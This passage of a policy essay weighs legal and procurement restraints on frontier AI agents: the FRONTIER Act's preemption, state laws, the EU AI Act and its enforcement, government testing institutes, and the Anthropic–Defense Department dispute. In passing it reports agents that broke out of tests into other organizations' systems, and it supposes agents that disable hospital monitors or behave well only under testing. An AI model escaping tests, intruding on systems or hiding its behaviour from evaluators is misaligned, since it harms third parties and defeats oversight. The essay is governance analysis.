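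Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the secretary within 72 hours.

On paper, this is a much stronger restraint than a California disclosure rule. But the secretary could receive the referral and do nothing. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An uninterested secretary could therefore leave the whole federal government unable to act on that ground. The Commerce Department's alleged failure to pursue Megaspeed suggests this danger is realistic.

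An administration could also reduce the number of companies the bill covers. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. They would have to show that the excluded companies don't present catastrophic risks, though a sympathetic official might accept weak evidence.

The best protection against federal neglect is the provision that lets state attorneys general enforce the bill's reporting and audit duties. They could opt in to receive the reports, then seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. That could give California's attorney general more financial leverage than SB 53 does. However, state attorneys general couldn't order a halt to a release or enforce the secretary's emergency orders.

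Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. Unless Congress changed the dates, companies could spend that year under neither state disclosure duties nor the federal ones that would replace them.

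The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, also objects that the bill has no expiry date for preemption and no channel for whistleblowers. The June freeze was broader but would have ended after three years. The bill's preemption would last until Congress repealed it, even if the federal officials meant to take over had stopped enforcing the act.

### Ceiling or floor

Suppose federal law requires one outside audit a year, California requires two and Ohio requires none. Developers would then need at least one audit a year in every state. If the federal rule is a ceiling, California can't require a second, but if it is a floor, California can. Developers usually release the same agent across the country, so California's extra audit would benefit people in Ohio too.

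On November 19, after the Democrats' midterm victory, Trahan proposed changing the bill from a ceiling on state protections to a floor, so that it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her revision would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would add disclosures and audits for companies that let AI do most of the work of developing its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

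Two laws are harder to compare when each is stricter in a different way. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, which is stricter than a rule that requires injury. But it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. If it went provision by provision, the stricter reporting rule and the whistleblower protections could both survive, but developers would have to work out which parts of each law still applied.

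A floor also removes much of what industry hoped to gain from the bill. CCIA wants a single set of rules, and a floor lets California add its own. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by the end of November, and Trahan may proceed without him. Doing so could satisfy more Democrats but would make Republican votes and Trump's signature harder to get.

The original bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it expires with the current Congress in January, so any revised version will have to be introduced again. Keith reported on December 2 that Fiefia was not confident Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, did not expect a president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

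### Do conflicting state rules cause much harm?

Schruers argues that companies can't easily serve the whole country when states define AI products differently. He points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He also worries that small companies will leave states where compliance costs too much. These are reasonable complaints about the many state laws on chatbots, privacy and online services.

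CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of asking a few frontier developers for safety plans and incident reports.

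The argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's and both put their main duties on large companies that can afford compliance staff. Butler adds that Congress could match the strongest state protections, while ordinary preemption would resolve direct contradictions between federal and state law. This would give companies a common standard without removing the protections that states had already passed.

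Fiefia makes a different argument for state laws, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can give Congress examples to build on. He also says three years without new state laws would be "a lifetime in AI." But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and an agent that breaks into computers across the country is such a risk. His position therefore supports state action mainly until the federal government acts.

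### Who can remove these laws, who enforces them, and when they act

California's legislature can weaken SB 53, a court can strike it down, and Congress can preempt it, but neither a governor nor a president can repeal it alone. So far, disagreement in Congress has protected the states. In November, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, which may make new laws easier to pass. The greater threat is a bipartisan federal deal that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, because it would displace several state laws at once and might look like a victory for AI safety when it passed.

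Enforcement depends mainly on state attorneys general and, in New York, on the Department of Financial Services. They can act without the federal government's permission and may not share its politics. But they need staff who understand the evidence, and a $1 million penalty gives a rich developer little reason to delay a valuable release.

State laws can help sooner than ordinary lawsuits because developers have to publish their frameworks before anyone is injured. A frank risk report may also alert customers, insurers or legislators in time to respond. But publication doesn't stop a release. To stop one, a state would have to return to the kind of ban New York dropped, or the developer would have to be subject to a government elsewhere that can keep a model off its market.

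## Foreign law, above all the European Union's

The European Union can keep an AI model off a market of about 450 million people, and neither Congress nor an American president can preempt its laws. The leading American developers want European customers, so European rules can restrain them even when American officials have no interest in doing so. If developers follow those rules everywhere, people outside Europe benefit too.

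### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explains how the EU can set rules for companies around the world without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European standards, and it sells the European version everywhere if that costs less than making a second version for other countries. Bradford found this pattern in areas including privacy, antitrust, health and environmental rules.

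The Brussels effect needs a large market, regulators who can enforce the rules, stricter rules than other countries have, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the EU's draft AI Act. They tentatively expected companies to offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU and other governments to copy parts of the law. They thought the effect might extend to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run, because developers would want products built on them to meet European requirements by default.

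*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticizes the EU for using access to its market to impose rules on people who had no say in them. That is a reasonable complaint about many European laws, but people also have no say in the release of an agent that might harm them.

Agents meet most of the conditions. Europe's market is large, and its residents and businesses won't move abroad to use an agent. The AI Act applies to models on sale in Europe wherever they were trained, so developers can't avoid it by moving a data center. The Act's penalties are also much higher than California's.

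Europe's regulatory capacity, which Siegmann and Anderljung counted among its strengths, is less certain. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had only 36 people in its evaluation unit days before its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The rule determines whether a developer can release different versions of an agent in Europe and elsewhere. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer would train a second, less secure one for the rest of the world to save on safeguards. But releasing the same agent on different dates in different places costs almost nothing. To take invented figures, suppose an agent would earn €3 billion a year in Europe and €12 billion elsewhere. The AI Office objects to it, and fixing it would take three months. The developer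 would lose €750 million in revenue by delaying release in Europe alone and €3.75 billion by delaying it everywhere. It would therefore earn €3 billion more by releasing the unfixed agent outside Europe.

The Brussels effect should be strong for precautions that a developer builds into a model but weak for orders to wait, even though an agent whose safety is in doubt often should be delayed. A European objection could still matter elsewhere. If the agent later injured an American, that person could use the objection to show that the developer had known about the danger.

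### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk," the potential for large-scale harm through, for example, cyberattacks or loss of control. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether it poses systemic risk, so the rules could cover a smaller model that runs capable agents.

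Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also monitor the models once they are on the market and have outside experts test very capable ones, as Commission vice president Henna Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out the details. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the act.

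According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), Virkkunen said on December 1, 2026, that companies may not continue developing, selling or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. This prohibition goes further than the laws of California and New York. But under the code, the developer itself first decides how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

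The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

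### What the Commission has done with its powers

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of tests and into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused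 them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but she said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. On November 9 she was still describing investigations as a possible next step, although several newspapers called the inquiry an investigation.

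OpenAI could argue that the act doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in a test and the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission, although OpenAI never meant to test its agents on a real company. If a court sided with the developers, the Commission could do much less about warning signs before a release.

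Europe's record with online platforms suggests that penalties will be slow. Since April 2023 the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings under its Digital Services Act and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The largest fine was €550 million, against the Chinese retailer AliExpress. The Commission says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines. It recently closed one case against Meta after the company agreed to make changes.

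In a November letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026), civil society organizations and researchers urged EU leaders to escalate, if necessary to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, made a similar point to his EU colleagues on December 1 and proposed using the EU's publicly supported computing centers to help the AI Office check safeguards independently, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*.

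### Delays and American pressure

Europe has weakened other parts of its AI law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence suits easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its system did. In February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

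In June 2026 the member states gave final approval to changes to the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The Commission has since published the first of these standards.

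Europe evidently hasn't lost interest in AI rules altogether. The package did not postpone the rules for frontier models. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

American pressure may have contributed to the delays, but how much is unclear. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in those rules. But the Commission had proposed the postponement a few days earlier, and European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for one in July. Pressure could do more damage by making the Commission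 reluctant to act against an American developer, because outsiders would struggle to tell reluctance from caution.

### Suing over defective software

The EU did adopt a different liability reform, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. It applies only to products that go on the market after December 8.

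In the earlier hospital example, the injured patient could seek evidence from the developer. In some cases, a court could also presume that the agent was defective or that the defect caused the injury, unless the developer proved otherwise. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists both changes, which would help when harm is hard to trace inside a complicated system.

The people who lost their savings would still have trouble recovering them, because the product directive covers injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped them. Companies can't claim under the product directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under another law. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of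 the time, unless the member state has excluded this defense. The defense might cover an agent that passes every known test and then misbehaves.

By June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft bills to implement the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to rely on existing national law.

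### Keeping an agent out of Europe

Developers have withheld products from the EU before. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in the United States in January 2025. The next month it extended Operator to Britain, Japan, India and other countries, but not to the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States and Britain, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions.

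These cases are poor evidence that the AI Act restrains agents whose safety is in doubt. They all came before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for frontier models, and where the reasons are known, they mainly involved privacy. But they show that developers will release a product elsewhere while Europeans wait. The delay may not keep Europeans safe, because an agent that a customer starts in Ohio can break into a hospital in Lyon.

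A single regulator has sometimes changed a product quickly. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority could issue the order immediately, without finishing a long case first. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

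A developer could also ship a separate European version of its agent, for example one that can't make payments. This would be much cheaper than training another model, because the developer can switch off an agent's tools without changing the model. European users would get some protection, but the Brussels effect would not extend it to users elsewhere.

The law is least clear about agents that a developer uses only inside the company. The AI Act's preamble says its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but the next sentence says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Each side in a dispute could cite one of these sentences, so a company could use a possibly unsafe agent for its own research for months before the Commission established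 whether it had authority over the agent.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare for safety incidents. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation.

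But South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a company with €50 billion in annual revenue takes in within fifteen seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's market alone is too small to make a developer change a model worldwide.

South Korea's act fits Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction that other governments would adopt laws inspired by Europe's. The legislature passed it in December 2024, a few months after the EU's AI Act became law, and like the EU's act, it puts heavier duties on riskier systems. If more countries required the same tests, a developer would lose more customers by skipping them, and releasing an agent everywhere except Europe would become less attractive.

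### Who can remove European law, who enforces it, and when it acts

No American government can repeal the AI Act. The European Parliament and the member states can change it if the Commission proposes a change, and the package that postponed the high-risk rules took only about seven months from proposal to final approval. The frontier rules could be postponed too if enough governments decided they were hurting European companies. But Europe and the United States won't necessarily lose interest at the same time. The Commission began enforcing its rules for frontier models while the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

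Enforcement depends on the Commission, which has to weigh those rules against trade, defense and everything else Europe wants from Washington. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on a model to report violations, but they can't make the AI Office act on a report. The product directive relies less on political will once it is in national law, because an injured person can sue without the Commission's help.

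The AI Act can restrain a developer earlier than most lawsuits can, since its duties don't depend on an injury. But nobody has to approve a release, so the AI Office must either learn about a possibly dangerous agent from the developer or find the danger itself. To find it, the office needs access to the model and staff who know how to test it. Several governments outside the EU have been trying to secure both since 2023 through their own testing institutes.

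## Procurement conditions and government testing institutes

Governments buy AI even when they have passed no AI safety law. As customers, they can demand to test an agent, and refuse it if it fails, without the legislature's permission.

### How a purchase contract restrains a developer

Suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs wants an agent to watch the patient monitors in its hospitals. Its contract could let it test the agent before paying and every three months afterward, and require the developer to report any serious incident within 72 hours. If a test went badly, the department could stop using the agent and stop paying. The developer would accept these terms because it wants the sale. If the agent disabled a monitor in one hospital, the department would hear about it within days and could switch the agent off in the others, whereas a court might not hear about it for years.

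Such terms can also help people who never signed the contract. Once a developer has written up test results for one customer, it can share them with others at almost no cost, and fixing a fault in a model benefits everyone who uses it. In 2024, Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance on Acquisition of AI in the Federal Government* predicted that federal purchasing terms would influence industry standards in this way.

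Procurement conditions have a limited effect because a developer can build a separate product for the government. Anthropic, for example, has "Claude Gov" models for national security customers. Government contracts are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. A contract worth $100 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion.

### Federal purchasing rules before and after January 2025

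The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the general rules on how federal agencies buy and use AI. Under Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2024 and a purchasing memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), that September. In April 2025, under Trump, it replaced both. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced the purchasing memo. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in a White House release (2025) that bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes had slowed agencies' adoption of AI.

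| Safeguard | Rules of 2024 | Rules of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for the agency to test during the contract | Required for AI that affects rights or safety | Required for AI contracts generally |
| Duty to stop using AI that doesn't meet minimum safety practices | Yes, subject to waivers | Yes, subject to waivers |
| Notice of serious AI incidents, normally within 72 hours | Required where practicable, for AI that affects rights or safety | No such term |
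| Results of red-teaming | Required for general-purpose generative AI bought for wide use | No such term |
| Agency's freedom to disclose test results | Contracts may not forbid it | Contracts may not forbid disclosure inside the government |
| AI in national security systems | Exempt from the purchasing memo | Exempt from the purchasing memo |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found that the Trump administration cut back the Biden memos' provisions on bias and equity but kept their basic structure, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The texts of the memos support this finding, though Friedler may be inclined to see the first Biden memo as durable because she contributed to it as a White House official.

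One reason for the continuity is that two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, direct OMB to issue guidance of this kind. Trump could revoke Biden's order 14110 on his own, but not those statutes. Friedler and Selbst add that a government this large needs such documents to function.

The losses matter more for agents than for older software. An agency that tests an agent four times a year can still miss what it does between tests, when incident notices would help. Separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents would cover some break-ins, but perhaps not an agent that disabled a monitor without breaching anything. The limit on disclosure also makes it harder for other customers to learn from a bad result. The duty to collect red-teaming results applied to contracts put out for bids from March 23, 2025, eleven days before OMB replaced the memo, so it had little time to take effect.

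The minimum practices include testing before use, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. But they apply only when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. They would cover the hospital agent but probably not an agent that only drafted letters, even if the second agent was just as capable of breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

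Agencies can also avoid the practices legally. OMB exempts small, short pilot programs and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The Federation of American Scientists considers the 2025 rules similar to the earlier ones but thinks consistent enforcement will be harder because each agency now has more discretion.

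### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A customer can use its buying power to remove restrictions as well as to impose them. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove restrictions this way in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 27 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the department's quarrel with Anthropic.

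American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms for the Defense Department always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

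That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

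Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The department had a reasonable argument about democracy. Hegseth said that no supplier should have a veto over the military, and many people would rather leave such decisions to elected officials than to a company. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used in them, given the harm a mistake could do. The department was therefore demanding an agent for a use that the agent's developer considered unsafe.

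The court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions the company challenged. The government's threats were also inconsistent, since one was to use the Defense Production Act, which is for companies that national security depends on.

But the court also said that the department is free to choose its supplier. So a developer may refuse a buyer's terms without being punished, and the buyer may insist on them and go elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The department's buying power had led Anthropic to loosen most of its restrictions before anyone threatened the company, and the ruling doesn't restore them.

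It didn't end the dispute either. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the second designation in a different court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block that designation for the time being (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). This is probably why Under Secretary Emil Michael said after the August ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

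Anthropic could not have enforced its two restrictions because it could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. It had to rely on the department to comply. A government that imposes safety terms on a developer must likewise rely on the developer to comply, unless the contract lets the government test the agent itself.

The designation did show that a government's terms can bind companies other than the developer. According to DW, other defense contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work. An administration that cared about agent safety could similarly require its contractors to use only agents that had passed an outside test. Thousands of companies would then have a reason to ask developers for the test, and that demand would affect a developer far more than losing one contract.

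### State governments and large companies as buyers

State governments can also set purchasing terms, and the FRONTIER Act would expressly leave them free to do so. California could therefore refuse to buy an agent for its public hospitals unless the developer shared its test results, even if Congress barred the state from passing a law that required developers to share them. The developer could still sell the same agent to private hospitals without sharing the results.

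*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that major purchasers, investors and insurers reward careful developers by writing safety criteria into their contracts and checks. The recommendation is based on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, so it is more a proposal than a record of what purchasers have done.

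Large companies probably matter more to a developer's income than any single agency does, but they have less reason to ask for safeguards that protect outsiders. A bank will want proof that an agent won't leak its customers' data or make unauthorized payments. It has little reason to pay extra, or wait six months, for an agent that is less likely to attack a hospital, and it may worry that a competing bank will start using the agent first. Private buyers can therefore make agents more reliable for customers without doing much for outsiders, whom a government is at least supposed to care about.

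### Building expertise before writing rules

A purchaser's right to test an agent is of little use without people who know how to test it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend heavily on that expertise now and wait to adopt stricter rules until it is clear which ones they need.

The case for preparing now without writing detailed rules yet rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to control it. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and give officials suitable legal powers. If all four are right, a government that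 waits until the danger is obvious will start too late, and detailed rules written today will probably be the wrong ones.

Winter and Bullock cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of a rule that would have become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because a legislature would have to pass a new bill each time.

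Winter and Bullock would begin by having the government collect information from developers. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

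Winter and Bullock would next introduce audits and legal protection for employees who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They also want governments to test models themselves, pay experts more, and keep a "reserve corps" of private specialists for emergencies. They would use procurement to help protect AI models from theft. The Defense Department already requires many contractors to meet cybersecurity standards, and the government could also require contractors to meet model security standards.

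The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being useless. If the danger is real, a $300 million program would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. But the same calculation would justify almost any program somebody claimed might help, so governments can't use it to choose which ones to fund.

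A more serious worry is that officials will misuse the powers they are given. Winter and Bullock give the Anthropic dispute as an example. They think the government was abusing emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation, but that an administration might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency. So they leave stronger emergency powers off their list and favor measures that would be harder to abuse, such as safety testing. They also suggest using the government's buying power to limit its own abuses, by forbidding officials to use AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders.

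People who want strict licensing now will find Winter and Bullock's plan too timid. Winter and Bullock reply that even these people should support it, since stricter measures have no realistic chance of passing soon. This is partly persuasive, but the plan is meant to impose almost no burden on developers today, so it would do little to delay an agent that is already ready for release. It also assumes that somebody will recognize the right moment to regulate, which might not happen if an agent behaves well in every test, as in Carlsmith's worst case.

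### The British, American and European institutes

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an office that tests advanced models, but the offices differ greatly in what they can make a developer do.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry, and no act of Parliament gives it power over developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an office in the Commerce Department and has no statute of its own either. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 but kept testing models, so a technical office can evidently outlast the political enthusiasm that created it. The EU AI Office has a much firmer legal basis because its powers come from the AI Act.

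Winter and Bullock put the British institute's funding at roughly ten times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, but they think a government that takes the technology seriously should spend far more. Both the Sunak and Starmer governments judged the British institute partly by whether it hired researchers from frontier developers. The American office and the EU AI Office, which has a 36-person evaluation unit, have more trouble hiring. Private employers can pay many times a government salary, American federal hiring is slow, and the EU faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff.

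The British and American institutes can test some models before release, and sometimes test together or share results, but neither can stop a release. Broadband Breakfast describes the work of CAISI, the American institute, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as voluntary. The EU AI Office can keep a model off the market, but its powers mostly don't cover testing before release, so it has no assured early access.

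The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have established CAISI in law, put it in charge of overseeing the largest developers and given it $300 million over three years. If Winter and Bullock's ratio is right, $100 million a year would be more than ten times what CAISI has now. A later commerce secretary would also have found it harder to close an office that Congress had created.

Expanding CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is about the least controversial thing Congress could do on AI safety. The idea had few public opponents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for CAISI, and Trump's AI Action Plan has a section on building up evaluations. But Congress hasn't passed the original draft or the FRONTIER Act that replaced it.

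### Is a test without a veto a brake?

An institute that can test an agent but not forbid its release doesn't, by itself, make the release slower, more expensive or illegal. The developer can go ahead despite a bad result. If testing is voluntary, the developer can also stop submitting models, which gives the institute a reason to soften what it publishes.

The result can still help others restrain the release. Suppose the British institute finds that the hospital agent disables monitors in 2 percent of its test runs, and tells both the developer and CAISI. The developer might fix the fault, if only because releasing the agent without a fix has become riskier. An injured patient's lawyer could use the result to show that the harm was foreseeable. An insurer could raise the premium or refuse to cover the agent. The Department of Veterans Affairs could decline to buy it.

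The 2024 purchasing memo let agencies accept the American institute's test reports as part of the red-teaming evidence they had to collect from vendors. The 2025 memo has no equivalent provision, so a buyer can still use a test result but has no standing instruction to look for one.

All of these responses require the result to reach somebody outside the institute and the developer. A confidential warning helps only if the developer is willing to act on it. However, publishing a detailed account of how an agent broke into a hospital could help criminals do the same. An institute could avoid most of that risk by publishing how often an agent failed and keeping the method secret. Without at least that much disclosure, the objection is largely correct.

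### How far contracts and institutes depend on political will

A new administration can rewrite purchasing memos within months, as Trump's did, but the statutes behind them require it to replace them. Terms in a signed contract normally last until the contract ends or both sides change them. The British and American institutes are easier to weaken, because ministers and secretaries can cut their budgets or change their purpose without passing a law. The EU AI Office would keep its powers unless the EU amended the AI Act, although a small budget could leave it unable to use them.

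The buyer enforces a purchase contract, so a government agency that wants the newest AI agent quickly may waive its own conditions. State agencies and private customers can enforce their contracts regardless of the federal government's views, but someone injured by an agent usually can't enforce a contract between its developer and a customer. The two national testing institutes have no rules to enforce, while the EU's AI Office has rules it can enforce if the European Commission is willing to offend the US government.

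Procurement conditions and government testing can both take effect before an agent causes harm. But a purchaser normally tests an agent after the developer has decided to sell it, and a refusal keeps the agent out of that purchaser's systems only. The British and American institutes can find a problem earlier, while the developer still has time to fix it, but only in the models that developers choose to show them.

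## Two objections to looking for substitutes for regulation

Some people who worry about AI agents think looking for substitutes is a distraction, because only binding national or international rules would be strong enough. Other people object that a restraint should end once voters or their representatives stop supporting it.

### Political will as the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) makes the fullest case for working on political will first. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risks, and he admits that he would benefit if funders agreed with him. He is mainly arguing against more research, but his reasoning also applies to lawsuits and insurance. He argues that companies under competitive pressure don't adopt even well-known safety measures, so governments have to enforce them, and that governments won't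 do so until the people who run them believe there is a problem.

The ratings organization SaferAI gives its highest risk management score, only 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would get 59 percent. Segerie also cites Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who thinks about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger from AI systems with unintended goals. Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to adopt.

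Segerie divides a policymaker's path from awareness to action into four levels:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: is convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival.
- Level 2: actively pushes for protection against that threat.
- Level 3: keeps pushing when it is costly or nobody else will.

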